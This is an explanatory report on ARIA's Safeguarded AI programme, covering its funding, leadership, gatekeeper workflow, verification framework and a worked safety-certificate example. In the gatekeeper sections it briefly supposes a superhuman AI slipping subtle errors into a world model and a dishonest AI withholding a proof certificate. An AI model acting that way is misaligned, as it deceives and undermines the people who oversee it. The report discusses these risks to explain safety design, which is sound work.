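# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a government bet on guaranteed-safe AI with a distant payoff

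## What ARIA is and what the programme set out to do

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk science. It set out to show that people could use very capable AI systems where mistakes could do serious harm, such as in running an electricity grid, with a mathematical guarantee that the systems would stay within agreed limits. ARIA published the programme thesis, which sets out what the programme is betting on, in February 2024 and launched the programme publicly on 11 April. The Next Web reported at the launch, in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), that ARIA wanted a scalable proof of concept in one domain by the end of the programme. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027, according to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026),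 the second version of the thesis.

### The agency

The UK Parliament created ARIA through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which became law on 24 February 2022. The agency came into being on 25 January 2023. It is a corporation legally separate from the Crown, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors and funds it. Ministers appoint the chair, can attach conditions to grants and can demand information. The Act lets them direct ARIA's work only on grounds of national security, so a minister who thought this programme a waste of money would have to act through the agency's budget. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency before 24 February 2032.

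Section 3 of the Act, on "tolerance to failure", lets ARIA give particular weight to large potential benefits from research that carries a high risk of failing. This permission is a little weaker than the mandate that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, reads into it in ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). But it still means that if Safeguarded AI produced nothing useful, that alone would not show that ARIA had spent the money badly. That would depend on whether the potential benefits and the chance of success looked good enough at the start, and whether ARIA responded sensibly once that chance changed.

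ARIA is also exempt from freedom-of-information law, because the 2022 Act does not add it to the list of bodies that must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The 2022 Act does require ARIA to keep public records, and it allows the parliamentary ombudsman to investigate the agency. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits ARIA's accounts, and ARIA must report to Parliament every year. But outsiders have no right under freedom-of-information law to see papers showing why ARIA rejected a proposal or what milestones it set for a team. Much of the evidence about the programme's decisions therefore comes from ARIA itself.

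ARIA started with at least £800m, of which Safeguarded AI's £59m is roughly 7%. *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light*, a 2022 note by patent attorneys at Marks & Clerk, gives the £800m as a four-year budget, while Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* gives about the same sum over five years. In June 2025 the government's spending review promised ARIA at least £1bn more for the four years to 2030, as Times Higher Education reported in *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). DSIT's detailed plan (2025) allocates slightly more, £1.22bn over those four years. Annual funding rises from £184m in 2025/26 to £220m in 2026/27 and reaches £400m in 2029/30.

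Spending initially lagged behind these figures. ARIA spent £30.7m in 2024–25, then £152.3m in 2025–26, against a limit of £183.9m. The agency does not aim to spend its full limit. It moves money between projects during the year as results come in, and treats the power to shrink or stop a project as part of getting value for money. In March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes.

### How directors run programmes

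ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency often credited with the internet and GPS. ARIA mainly copied DARPA's way of delegating authority, which is to hire technical experts for a fixed term and let each build and run a research portfolio. ARIA's equivalents are its programme directors, who typically serve three years with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*.

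A director first picks a neglected area of research (an "opportunity space", in ARIA's terms) and then designs a programme within it. The corporate plan from ARIA (2024) gives directors creative control and flexibility over how they fund research, whom they fund and what the work is. As checks on this freedom, outside experts review each programme against set criteria, according to ARIA's *Looking beyond what exists today to the breakthroughs we’ll need tomorrow*, and most of the money goes out through open calls. The director then works closely with the funded teams, which ARIA calls Creators, setting their technical goals and redirecting them where necessary. The agency has also been quick. In *Stay bold, ARIA*, his farewell note as chief executive, Gur recalls that its first small-grant call asked for three-page applications and promised decisions in three weeks.

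All this makes a programme depend heavily, for a limited time, on one director's view of a field. This is in tension with research that may need a decade or more to produce results, because the director who chose it will have left long before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. ARIA accepts this, but argues that a deadline makes directors bolder and more willing to cut what isn't working, and says it designs programmes to continue after their founders leave.

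### The people

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", founded Safeguarded AI. He is a software engineer with a mixed scientific background who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and was a senior engineer at Twitter. ARIA's original programme page credits him with five years' work on how mathematics could make AI reliable. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) quotes him as saying at the launch that AI could have safety assurances like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. He led the programme for almost three years and is now its technical advisor.

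Nora Ammann had taken over as programme director by May 2026. She had helped run the programme as its technical specialist since before it began, and had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists together to study the foundations of intelligent behaviour. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still listed her as director in mid-October 2026. By 2 December the page's team list included no programme director. The page gave no explanation and still carried the news of her appointment.

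Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, joined as scientific director in August 2024. His current role is unclear. He is not on ARIA's team lists from October and December 2026, but those may cover only core staff.

ARIA's first chief executive, the entrepreneur Ilan Gur, publicly endorsed the programme at its launch. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who specialises in security and in proving software correct, succeeded him in February 2026. She came from DARPA, where she had created the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Ammann's thesis relies on HACMS as evidence that the basic approach can work.

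### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A model that was at the frontier in early 2024, when Dalrymple wrote the first thesis, is far behind it in late 2026.

*AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a level that transforms society. Someone with short timelines expects this within a few years. The *payoff horizon* of a piece of research is the time between funding it and the point at which its results can reduce risk from AI. Judging whether research will help in time requires both. Suppose a tool funded in 2024 takes ten years to mature and spread, so it starts to reduce risk in 2034. It will be ready in time if transformative AI arrives in 2045, but if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the tool will miss the first six years of the danger.

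*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification, with a computer checking the proof. A very small program is enough to see how it differs from testing. The program takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger: if a is at least b, it returns a; otherwise it returns b. The specification has three clauses:

- the result is at least a;
- the result is at least b;
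- the result is equal to a or to b.

A tester would try some pairs of numbers, but 64-bit numbers form about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs, too many to test them all. The proof has two cases. If a is at least b, the program returns a, which is one of the inputs and at least as large as both. Otherwise b is greater than a, the program returns b, and the same reasoning applies with the letters swapped. These cases cover every pair, so the program is always correct. A proof checker, itself a small program, can confirm each step, so people don't need to trust whoever or whatever found the proof.

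Without the third clause, a program that ignores its inputs and always returns the largest number the machine can store would also pass, with an equally valid proof. The proof covers only the specification, so if the specification leaves out something people care about, the checker will not detect the omission. This is a central difficulty for Safeguarded AI. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

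Formal verification also works on serious software. Fisher's HACMS programme used seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with a machine-checked proof, and verified components like it withstood expert attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The principle was therefore not in doubt when ARIA began, but the effort of writing proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. An electricity grid is harder still to verify because it is not just a program. Before anyone can prove that an AI controller will keep a grid stable, someone has to describe mathematically how the grid behaves, including the effects of weather and equipment failures.

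### Three strands

The original plan divided the work into three "technical areas".

- The **tooling strand** was to build the languages in which people and AI systems could write down a *world model* (an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which an AI acts) and a *safety specification* (a precise statement of what must not happen, usually with a limit on its probability). It was also to build the software that stores these and checks *proof certificates*, the records that let a small trusted program confirm a proof.
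- The **machine-learning strand** was to use frontier models to help experts write world models, and to train autonomous systems that could work with the tools.
- The **applications strand** was to put such a system to work in a setting where software meets physical equipment or operations, with grid balancing and clinical trials among the early suggestions, and show that it earned its keep.

ARIA renumbered these in 2026. Tooling is still Technical Area 1, though the first thesis called it "Scaffolding". Machine learning was Technical Area 2 until November 2025, when ARIA cancelled its main stage because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire [many of the needed abilities](#) soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Applications, formerly Technical Area 3, then became Technical Area 2, with a new focus on cybersecurity.

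The first call for proposals shows how early the starting point was. It offered £3.5m for theory within the tooling strand. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams were to produce a single definition, about as long as a dissertation, of the languages that everyone else in the programme would use. It had to cover the languages' grammar and exact mathematical meaning, and to handle several kinds of uncertainty as well as neural networks as parts of the systems under study.

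### Why the bet was a long one

The programme had to develop its tools before it could demonstrate a guarantee. Guaranteeing the behaviour of an AI that runs a grid means proving a theorem about it, which requires a world model. Nobody can write that model without a language that can express both the physics of the grid and the logic of its control software.

In Ammann's account of the original thesis, a convincing demonstration in a real industry would help build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only once a proof shows that it meets its safety specification. Under that thesis, most of the reduction in risk from advanced AI would come from this agreement, which had to wait for working guarantees because governments and companies were unlikely to bind themselves to a method that nobody had seen work. Agreement was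 also the one step that ARIA could not buy, since the agency can pay mathematicians to define a language but cannot pay rival AI developers or states to accept a common rule.

The delays therefore add up. Even if the programme had fully succeeded technically in late 2027, the hoped-for agreement would still have had to be negotiated outside the programme.

The second thesis abandons the idea of reaching such an agreement in time, but Ammann still describes the tooling work as a set of long-horizon technical bets. In her most ambitious framing, she compares it to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most modern databases, and to the SQL software that grew up around it. The first commercial SQL database went on sale in 1979, nine years after Codd's paper. Ammann expects a similar delay, with the most important uses of the toolkit coming from other people after ARIA's funding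 has ended.

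## Why ARIA judged the work worth public money

The case for funding Safeguarded AI began with doubts about testing AI systems. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*, set out the beliefs behind his opportunity space a few months before the programme existed. He expected future AI systems to find and exploit situations beyond human experience, so human-designed tests would not be reliable enough to certify them. He thought mathematical proof could offer a firmer basis, and hardly anyone in AI was working on it. ARIA merged this opportunity space into a broader one in August 2026, but says in its entry for the document that the original beliefs still hold.

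### What testing can show

Developers look for dangerous behaviour in AI models mainly in two ways. In an evaluation, or "eval", they put a fixed set of questions to a model and measure how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple reduced evals to a rule for when to release a model, then gave the rule he would prefer. He drew both as diagrams, but in ordinary notation they look like this:

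| Approach | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|
| Eval | E[unsafe(M(q))] ≤ p%, for questions q drawn from Q |
| Guarantee | ∀C ∈ I: E[unsafe(A in C)] ≤ p% |

E is the average of "Unsafe", which is 1 for an unsafe result and 0 for a safe one, so E is the probability of an unsafe result. The threshold p is the risk people have agreed to accept. In the eval, M is a frontier model, Q is a finite set of questions, and M(q) is the model's answer to question q.

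In the guarantee, A is an AI system and C is one plausible starting condition where it will work. For an electricity grid, C might include the weather, the level of demand and which power stations are out of service. I is the infinite family of all such conditions, and ∀ means "for every". The safety requirement now applies to a trajectory, the whole course of events once the system starts work, rather than to a single answer.

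Both rules allow some risk. The guarantee averages over chance events, but it does so separately for each starting condition, and even the worst condition has to pass. Suppose engineers test a grid controller on 1,000 scenarios. It never fails on 999 ordinary days, but always fails in the remaining scenario, a storm that cuts a major cable. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, so with p set at 1% it passes the eval, but it fails the guarantee because its chance of failure in the storm is 100%. If nobody had thought of the storm, the eval would have found no failures. The guarantee covers the storm only if the family I includes it, so people still have to foresee the kinds of events that can happen.

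Testing can reveal a problem, but it gives only limited assurance that none exists. If a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen questions without one unsafe answer, its failure rate on such questions is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At a million questions a day, that still allows up to 300 unsafe answers daily. The result also gives no assurance about other kinds of question. Users can build software ("scaffolding") that repeatedly calls a model and feeds its answers back in, which creates far more situations than any eval can cover. Red-teamers choose their tests more cleverly than by random sampling, but they are few and cannot try everything. Dalrymple illustrated what testing can miss with Go programs that were much stronger than any human player but turned out to have surprising weaknesses.

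He had made the same point more abstractly in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023): only an argument that covers every possible situation can rule out failures in the untested ones.

This is a good argument against treating a clean test result as a guarantee of safety. But the eval covers a general-purpose model that the public can ask about anything, while the guarantee covers a system in an environment that someone has described mathematically. Dalrymple wanted a different way to build AI for work where reliability matters enough to justify the modelling, not a stricter test for chatbots. He left out entertainment, media, advertising and sales. He also accepted that existing safety techniques brought some benefit.

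### Three claims to refute

By Dalrymple's count in 2023, fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar methods. He thought quantitative guarantees got little attention even within AI safety because people believed they either wouldn't work or would take too long and deliver too little compared with simply using frontier models. He broke this scepticism into three claims and designed each strand of the programme to refute one of them.

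| Sceptical claim | Strand | Planned refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Tooling | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems |
| Even with a specification, an AI that provably meets it could not compete | Machine learning | A trained controller with verified limits on risk that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
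| Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them | Applications | An organisation that runs one in real production |

A sample specification in the thesis shows what the tooling strand would have to express. It requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm if the controller had done nothing. Writing this down requires a definition of harm and a model of events with and without the controller. Models from different fields also have to fit together. A lockdown changes electricity demand, for example, so an epidemic model may have to feed into a grid model.

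The machine-learning strand had to produce a certified controller that worked better than existing ones, both in normal conditions and when things went wrong. The applications strand then had to deal with the ordinary barriers to adoption, because a safe system doesn't reduce risk if everyone chooses a less safe one.

All three claims are that something cannot or will not happen, so one good example is enough to refute each. That made them suitable targets for a programme with limited money and time. But one example shows little about how widely the method would work, especially because Dalrymple's criteria for choosing application areas favoured easier cases. He wanted areas where the science was well understood, where small disturbances did not make the outcome unpredictable, and where there were existing controllers to compare against. A power grid roughly meets these criteria, but mass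 manipulation by AI, which a commenter on his 2023 list named as one of the hardest catastrophes to specify, does not. Dalrymple thought that success with any one strand would make the programme valuable, but that only success with all three would show a path to safe transformative AI.

### ARIA's own tests

ARIA judges a programme by whether it could change what people think is possible or valuable, whether it could bring massive social and economic returns, and whether its result would be unlikely without ARIA.

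If Dalrymple was right that most researchers think the approach is impossible, Safeguarded AI easily passes the first test, because a working example would change minds.

The potential returns were also large. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7bn for 2022/23, so a saving of just 1% would be worth £70m a year, more than the programme's budget. In its thesis, ARIA aimed for a demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds after costs. If deployment were worth £5bn, spending £59m would break even with a 1.2% chance of bringing it about. This calculation overstates the case for the programme, because ARIA was paying only for a proof of concept and companies would have to spend much more to put it into use. They might also get some of the same savings from ordinary AI.

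The case for public money depends most on the third test. Dalrymple wanted the tooling strand to work in public, with open-source code and no patents unless their owners pledged not to use them aggressively. This was partly to speed up adoption. He also hoped that rival developers and states would one day use the tools to check one another's AI systems against internationally agreed rules, which would be harder if the intellectual property were split among many owners. A company has little reason to pay for software that its competitors can use for free, and if it owned the software itself, those competitors would have little reason to rely on it.

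The machine-learning strand needed a public-spirited funder for nearly the opposite reason. A method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a harmful one, so Dalrymple wanted this work to be secret by default. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* made the planned £18m grant conditional on strong governance, including a diverse board to ensure that decisions about releasing the technology served humanity. Ordinary investors would be wary of a company whose board might refuse to sell its main product.

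ARIA could also wait for results without needing an early profit. In an interview for Gilliam's *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions* (2025), Gur compared venture capitalists to surfers looking for a wave that has started to form, and said ARIA's job was to create the wave. He also said that ARIA, unlike some American agencies, would not require other funders to share the cost. Safeguarded AI departed slightly from this, since in the 2024 thesis ARIA preferred a machine-learning organisation with at least one co-funder.

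The government already had the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), so ARIA had to explain why the field needed a second public body. In a later version of the first thesis, Dalrymple described the institute's work as technical research that directly informs policy, whereas ARIA would fund more fundamental research that might open up new options for safety and governance in three to ten years.

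These arguments give good reason to expect that private funders will spend too little on shared languages and proof checkers. They are much weaker for machine learning, because AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to make their models better at mathematics and programming. ARIA cancelled the £18m main stage in November 2025 for much the same reason. By then, nearly a third of the budget no longer met ARIA's third test.

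### From forum post to state programme

Dalrymple published a first draft of the idea in December 2022, before the programme began, as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that would help humanity "end the acute risk period", the years in which badly controlled AI could cause a global catastrophe, without creating a worse danger. The term "open agency" came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* for giving important tasks to open organisations of AI systems and people instead of to one opaque AI agent.

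Dalrymple's plan depended on four hypotheses:

- People can build a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that they can still understand.
- They can find measurable features of that model which, if kept within limits, make human survival very likely.
- AI can help prove that a system respects those limits, soon enough for the main developers to prefer this method.
- Developers can put a time limit on the system's goals, so that it does not fix humanity's future permanently.

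If any of these proved false, he expected people to find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That suited an agency legally permitted to fail, because the likely cost of being wrong was wasted money. He did not think every part of the work was harmless, however, as the secrecy rules for the machine-learning strand show.

Kolly and Segerie described the plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. AI systems close to human ability would go through about two million scientific papers and help build a model of the world, from quantum chemistry upwards. People would check the model line by line. Governments and other stakeholders would state their goals, and a bargaining procedure would choose between plans found by AI. An AI would then carry out one agreed task big enough to end the danger. Dalrymple thought building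 the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

The original route to funding, in Kolly and Segerie's roadmap, went from academic experiments to projects inside AI companies and then to an international consortium, without involving ARIA. In May 2023, supporters proposed an open-source version in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, mostly covering the modelling and the choice of what to model first. The idea might therefore have survived without ARIA, though neither effort offered close to £59m. By August 2023 Dalrymple was calling the plan Safeguarded AI, and in March 2024 he added a note to his first draft saying that the ARIA thesis had made most of it out of date.

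The programme kept the core of the plan: a world model, a safety specification and a machine-checked proof. Dalrymple replaced the single model of the whole world with separate models of particular systems, such as an electricity grid. He also replaced the one world-changing task with commercial uses, and made defence against rogue AI an eventual application. His 2023 list had also called for effectively global limits on the computing power used for AI, enforced by monitoring. In the thesis, he instead hoped that rivals would choose to cooperate once the safer path looked profitable and took less than 15 years.

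Other parts survived in weaker form. The shutdown timer in the 2023 list became a requirement for guarantees over limited periods. The bargaining procedure became research into how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks.

These changes gave ARIA a project it could fund. Its £59m could pay for a modelling language, a controller and a trial in industry, but not for a model of the world, and ARIA could not impose global limits on computing. The changes also made the funded work much less directly connected to the catastrophe that had motivated it. A better grid controller does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, so preventing that catastrophe now depended on the hoped-for agreement between developers and governments.

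### Was neglect a good sign?

Researchers may neglect a field because they overlooked it or because they looked at it and found it unpromising. The 0.4% figure doesn't show which happened here. It also covers only AI conferences, and much of the relevant research appears elsewhere. Dalrymple's thesis cites papers from TACAS, LICS and POPL, which are conferences on verification, logic and programming languages. His figure is evidence that AI researchers rarely used formal proof, but not that few people were working on it.

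The two groups may not have talked to each other enough. Gur described a similar gap in another ARIA programme, which brought about 50 plant scientists and synthetic biologists to a workshop. He thought most of them knew only around five of the others.

Gur also told Gilliam that an idea nobody likes is probably a bad one, and that ARIA should look for ideas that a minority of experts find very promising. Safeguarded AI fits this description. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post from February 2024, called it the most credible alternative to scaling up existing models. The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares doubted the technical hopes, but thought the plan might be feasible if they worked out. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post doubted the two central hypotheses, about the world model and the proofs, and found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe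 robot factory this way. Gur's test screens out ideas with no serious supporters, but it cannot show whether the supporters are right.

A better reason to discount the past neglect is that proofs were becoming easier to produce. Dalrymple wrote in 2023 that much of the most exciting work had become feasible only that year, with the latest language models. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods for verifying neural networks had also improved, from handling about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. If earlier researchers had rejected the approach because people would have to write enormous proofs by hand, their judgment was out of date.

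But these neural-network results mostly concerned how a network's output responds to changes in its input. Dalrymple pointed out that such properties are not enough to establish physical safety, which also requires a model of the surrounding world. Proofs were becoming easier to produce, which also weakens the case that ARIA was needed. If better AI was about to make the field promising, other funders and companies were likely to notice.

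A small prototype would have been the cheapest way to find out whether the sceptics were right. The reviewer who doubted the robot factory wanted prototypes that tested the most questionable assumptions, expected them to fail and thought it better to learn this early. One of the people who wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* said, after ARIA had funded the work, that the lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending more research of this kind to policymakers. He had hoped to see the method work in something like a Super Mario game.

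ARIA began with theory instead. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple moved early applications work from last place to second, but that work was meant to find out what users needed and gather data, not to test whether the proofs were possible. The field's neglect was a good reason to spend a few million pounds finding out whether the approach could work, but a much weaker reason to plan a £59m programme before anyone had built a small working example.

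## How the gatekeeper was supposed to guarantee safety

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple started the gatekeeper workflow from one frontier model. Developers would make several copies of it and train each copy for a different job:

1. Some copies help experts write the world model. They extract facts from scientific papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and sensor data, then propose changes to the model. People review every change, much as programmers review changes to shared code.
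2. Another copy discusses risks and benefits with the people the system will affect, and turns what they agree into a draft safety specification. People review this too.
3. Developers train a controller, the AI that will actually run the grid or the factory. They use reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), adapted so that the result is easy to verify as well as good at its job.
4. Another copy searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in every starting condition the world model allows. It writes the proof up as a certificate.
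5. A small, formally verified program checks the certificate. If the proof is invalid, the program returns an error message or a counterexample, and the AI tries again.
6. If the proof is valid, people decide whether to deploy the controller. It then runs alongside a monitor and a simpler backup controller.

Dalrymple limited the modelling AIs to roughly human ability but allowed the controller, which acts on the world, to be far more capable. The controller can be more capable because the checker will catch a faulty proof about it, however clever the AI that wrote the proof. Only human reviewers can catch a false assumption in the world model. If a superhuman AI wrote the model, it could include an error too subtle for them to notice, and every later proof would depend on that error.

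The proof also covers a mathematical description of the controller, not the software that would run the grid. Dalrymple wanted the tooling strand to produce software that reliably matched the verified description, but only as a stretch goal.

### The framework behind it

Three months after the thesis came a more general account, by seventeen researchers including Bengio and Ammann. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to any approach with three components, which they defined mathematically:

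- A **world model** takes the current state of the world and an action by the AI. It returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next and what the AI would observe.
- A **safety specification** gives each combination of controller and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone gets hurt.
- A **verifier** is an algorithm that calculates or estimates this score. The system passes if the result is within the range people have agreed to allow.

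The framework does not restrict how developers build the AI itself, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues graded each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a few of their levels.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a simulator trained on data, whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
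| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges use their intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 7: a search that concentrates on likely failures and would eventually cover every input | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

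A level 9 verifier also proves a limit on the chance of failure, but the proof can be too long for anyone to read. Dalrymple and colleagues thought this was good enough for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

In an updated version of the first thesis, Dalrymple set Safeguarded AI's targets below the top of these scales, at levels 2 to 4 for world models and levels 7 to 9 for verifiers. A level 7 search would find every failure if it ran forever, but if it stops after a week, nobody knows how much it has missed. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can also calculate how much remains unsearched. The programme could therefore have met its verification target without producing the kind of guarantee that had motivated it.

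### What the sample specification counts as harm

The thesis's sample specification, which limits harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ) < 1/10,000

Here ω stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as the weather and equipment failures. For each possible ω, the verifier has to compare what happens if the AI acts with what happens if it does nothing. The case counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first scenario but not in the second.

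This is stricter than asking the AI to reduce harm overall. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance of a storm that would cut power to district A and injure ten people there. The controller can redirect power from district B, which saves all ten but injures one person in B. Most people would probably approve, but the controller fails the specification, because the person in B would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, and a 1 in 500 chance of that is twenty times the limit.

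In other situations the rule is far too lenient. If an autopilot does nothing, the plane may crash and kill everyone on board. Because the passengers would have died anyway, the specification would not count their deaths against an autopilot that crashed the plane itself. A controller that never acts also always passes. Engineers would need to choose a sensible baseline for each application, such as the existing controller, and add separate performance requirements.

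*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) had already argued that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened will conflict with basic intuitions in some cases, so a definition has to consider what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some normal level for the situation, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. This would handle the autopilot better, because the normal level for a flight is a safe landing. But someone has to decide what is normal, and the researchers admitted that putting the definition into a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

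### A worked example

A simple example shows how a certificate can prove a limit on risk. Suppose a battery powers a hospital and holds up to 20 blocks of charge. Each minute, the controller buys electricity. With probability 0.8, the charge then rises by one block. With probability 0.2, demand is high and the charge falls by one block. The controller starts with at least 14 blocks and works until the battery is full. The forbidden region is a charge of zero, and the chance of reaching it before the battery is full must be below 1 in 10,000.

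The certificate is a formula that gives each charge level x a danger score:

V(x) = 2^(14 − x)

The score is 1 at 14 blocks. It doubles with every block lost and halves with every block gained, so it is 2 at 13 blocks, 16 at 10 and 16,384 when the battery is empty.

This is a simple case of a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a type of certificate that Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced and that Dalrymple cited in the thesis. To prove a limit of 1 in 10,000, the score has to meet four conditions:

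- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 at every permitted starting point. Here it is 1 at 14 blocks and lower above that.
- It is at least 10,000 in the forbidden region. Here it is 16,384.
- Until the battery is full or the score passes 10,000, the average score one minute later is lower than the current score by at least some fixed amount.

The last condition holds because the score falls by 20% a minute on average. If the current score is V, it halves with probability 0.8 and doubles with probability 0.2, so the average next score is 0.8 × V/2 + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V. The average fall is smallest at 19 blocks, about 0.006, so this can be the fixed amount.

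These conditions limit the risk because they constrain the average score across all possible futures, each followed until the battery is either full or empty. That average starts at 1 or less and never rises. Each future in which the battery runs out ends with a score of 16,384, so if more than 1 in 16,384 futures ended this way, they alone would bring the average above 1. The risk is therefore at most 1 in 16,384, or about 0.006%, which is within the limit.

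The battery is simple enough that we can also calculate the exact risk, which is about 1 in 268 million from 14 blocks. The certificate overstates this risk by a factor of more than 16,000, but that is harmless here because even the overstated risk is acceptable.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A program can check the battery certificate by comparing a few numbers and repeating one short calculation for each charge level. Finding the certificate takes more work, because most scores fail. If an AI proposed a score that grows eightfold with every block lost, the score's average would rise by 70% a minute, so the checker would reject it. A score that grows by only 20% per block passes the test of averages, but it reaches just 13 when the battery is empty, which proves only that the risk is below about 8%. The AI has to find a score between these extremes, and it can make any number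 of bad guesses because the checker will reject them. Even a dishonest AI could not get a false certificate past a correct checker, though it could refuse to find a certificate.

People usually can't write a suitable score by hand for a real system. In 2022, Žikelić and colleagues trained two neural networks together, one as the controller and one to provide the score, and tested the method on three simulated control tasks. The charge in a real battery varies continuously, so a checker can't test every level. Their method assumes a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring states, which lets the checker test a fine grid of points and leave a safety margin for the gaps.

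This kind of checking can still require a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables but a trillion for six, and a national electricity grid has thousands of variables. One of the main doubts about the approach is whether proofs can scale to systems of that size.

One way to reduce the problem is to split a task into stages and prove each stage separately. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) did this in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, for tasks in a simulated environment of nine rooms. The risks add up across stages, so a task with five stages, each with a guaranteed 98% chance of success, has an overall guarantee of only about 90%. They therefore also proved that the same type of certificate supports a tighter limit than they had shown in 2022. This work was close to the state of the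 art two months before ARIA published its thesis.

### When nobody knows the odds

The battery example assumed that the charge rises with probability 0.8. In practice, engineers may not know this number, perhaps because a nearby factory sometimes draws extra power and nobody can say how often. Economists call it *Knightian uncertainty* when people know what could happen but have no good basis for giving it a probability.

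A world model can handle this by giving a range. Suppose engineers are confident only that the probability of the charge rising is always at least 0.7. It may change in any way from minute to minute, and the model doesn't include how likely each value is. The verifier then has to check the worst case, 0.7, where the average next score is 0.7 × V/2 + 0.3 × 2V = 0.95V, which is still lower than V. The original certificate therefore still proves the limit of 1 in 16,384, even if the factory's owner deliberately varies the probability within that range to try to drain the battery.

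If a storm could reduce the probability to 0.5, the average score would rise by 25% a minute and the checker would reject the certificate. The rejection would be correct, because the battery would then have a 30% chance of running out before it was full.

The range from 0.7 upwards is an example of a *sound over-approximation*. A model is sound if it includes everything the real system can do, even if it also includes things the system never does. If the true probability is always 0.8, a model that allows anything from 0.7 to 1 is vague but sound, so a proof based on it applies to the real battery. A model that sets it at exactly 0.81 is nearly right, but it is unsound because it excludes 0.8, and a proof based on it may not apply to the battery.

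Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to treat people in the same way. No one can write a model that accurately predicts human behaviour and is also simple enough to audit. But a model can list what people might do, without probabilities, and the AI must then be safe whichever of these things they choose. This forces the AI to be more cautious, and if the list includes everything a person could physically do, there may be no useful controller that passes.

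Soundness also requires evidence about the world, because no proof can establish that engineers chose a wide enough range. Dalrymple and colleagues allowed for mistakes with a simple bound. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the battery model has a one in a million chance of being wrong each minute. Over a day of 1,440 minutes, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 0.14%, which is 14 times the permitted daily risk of 1 in 10,000. To keep model errors alone within that limit, engineers would need to be confident that the chance of an error was below about 1 in 14 million per minute. Few real-world models come with evidence that good, so the world model could easily be a bigger source of risk than anything the proof covers.

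### Monitoring and backup

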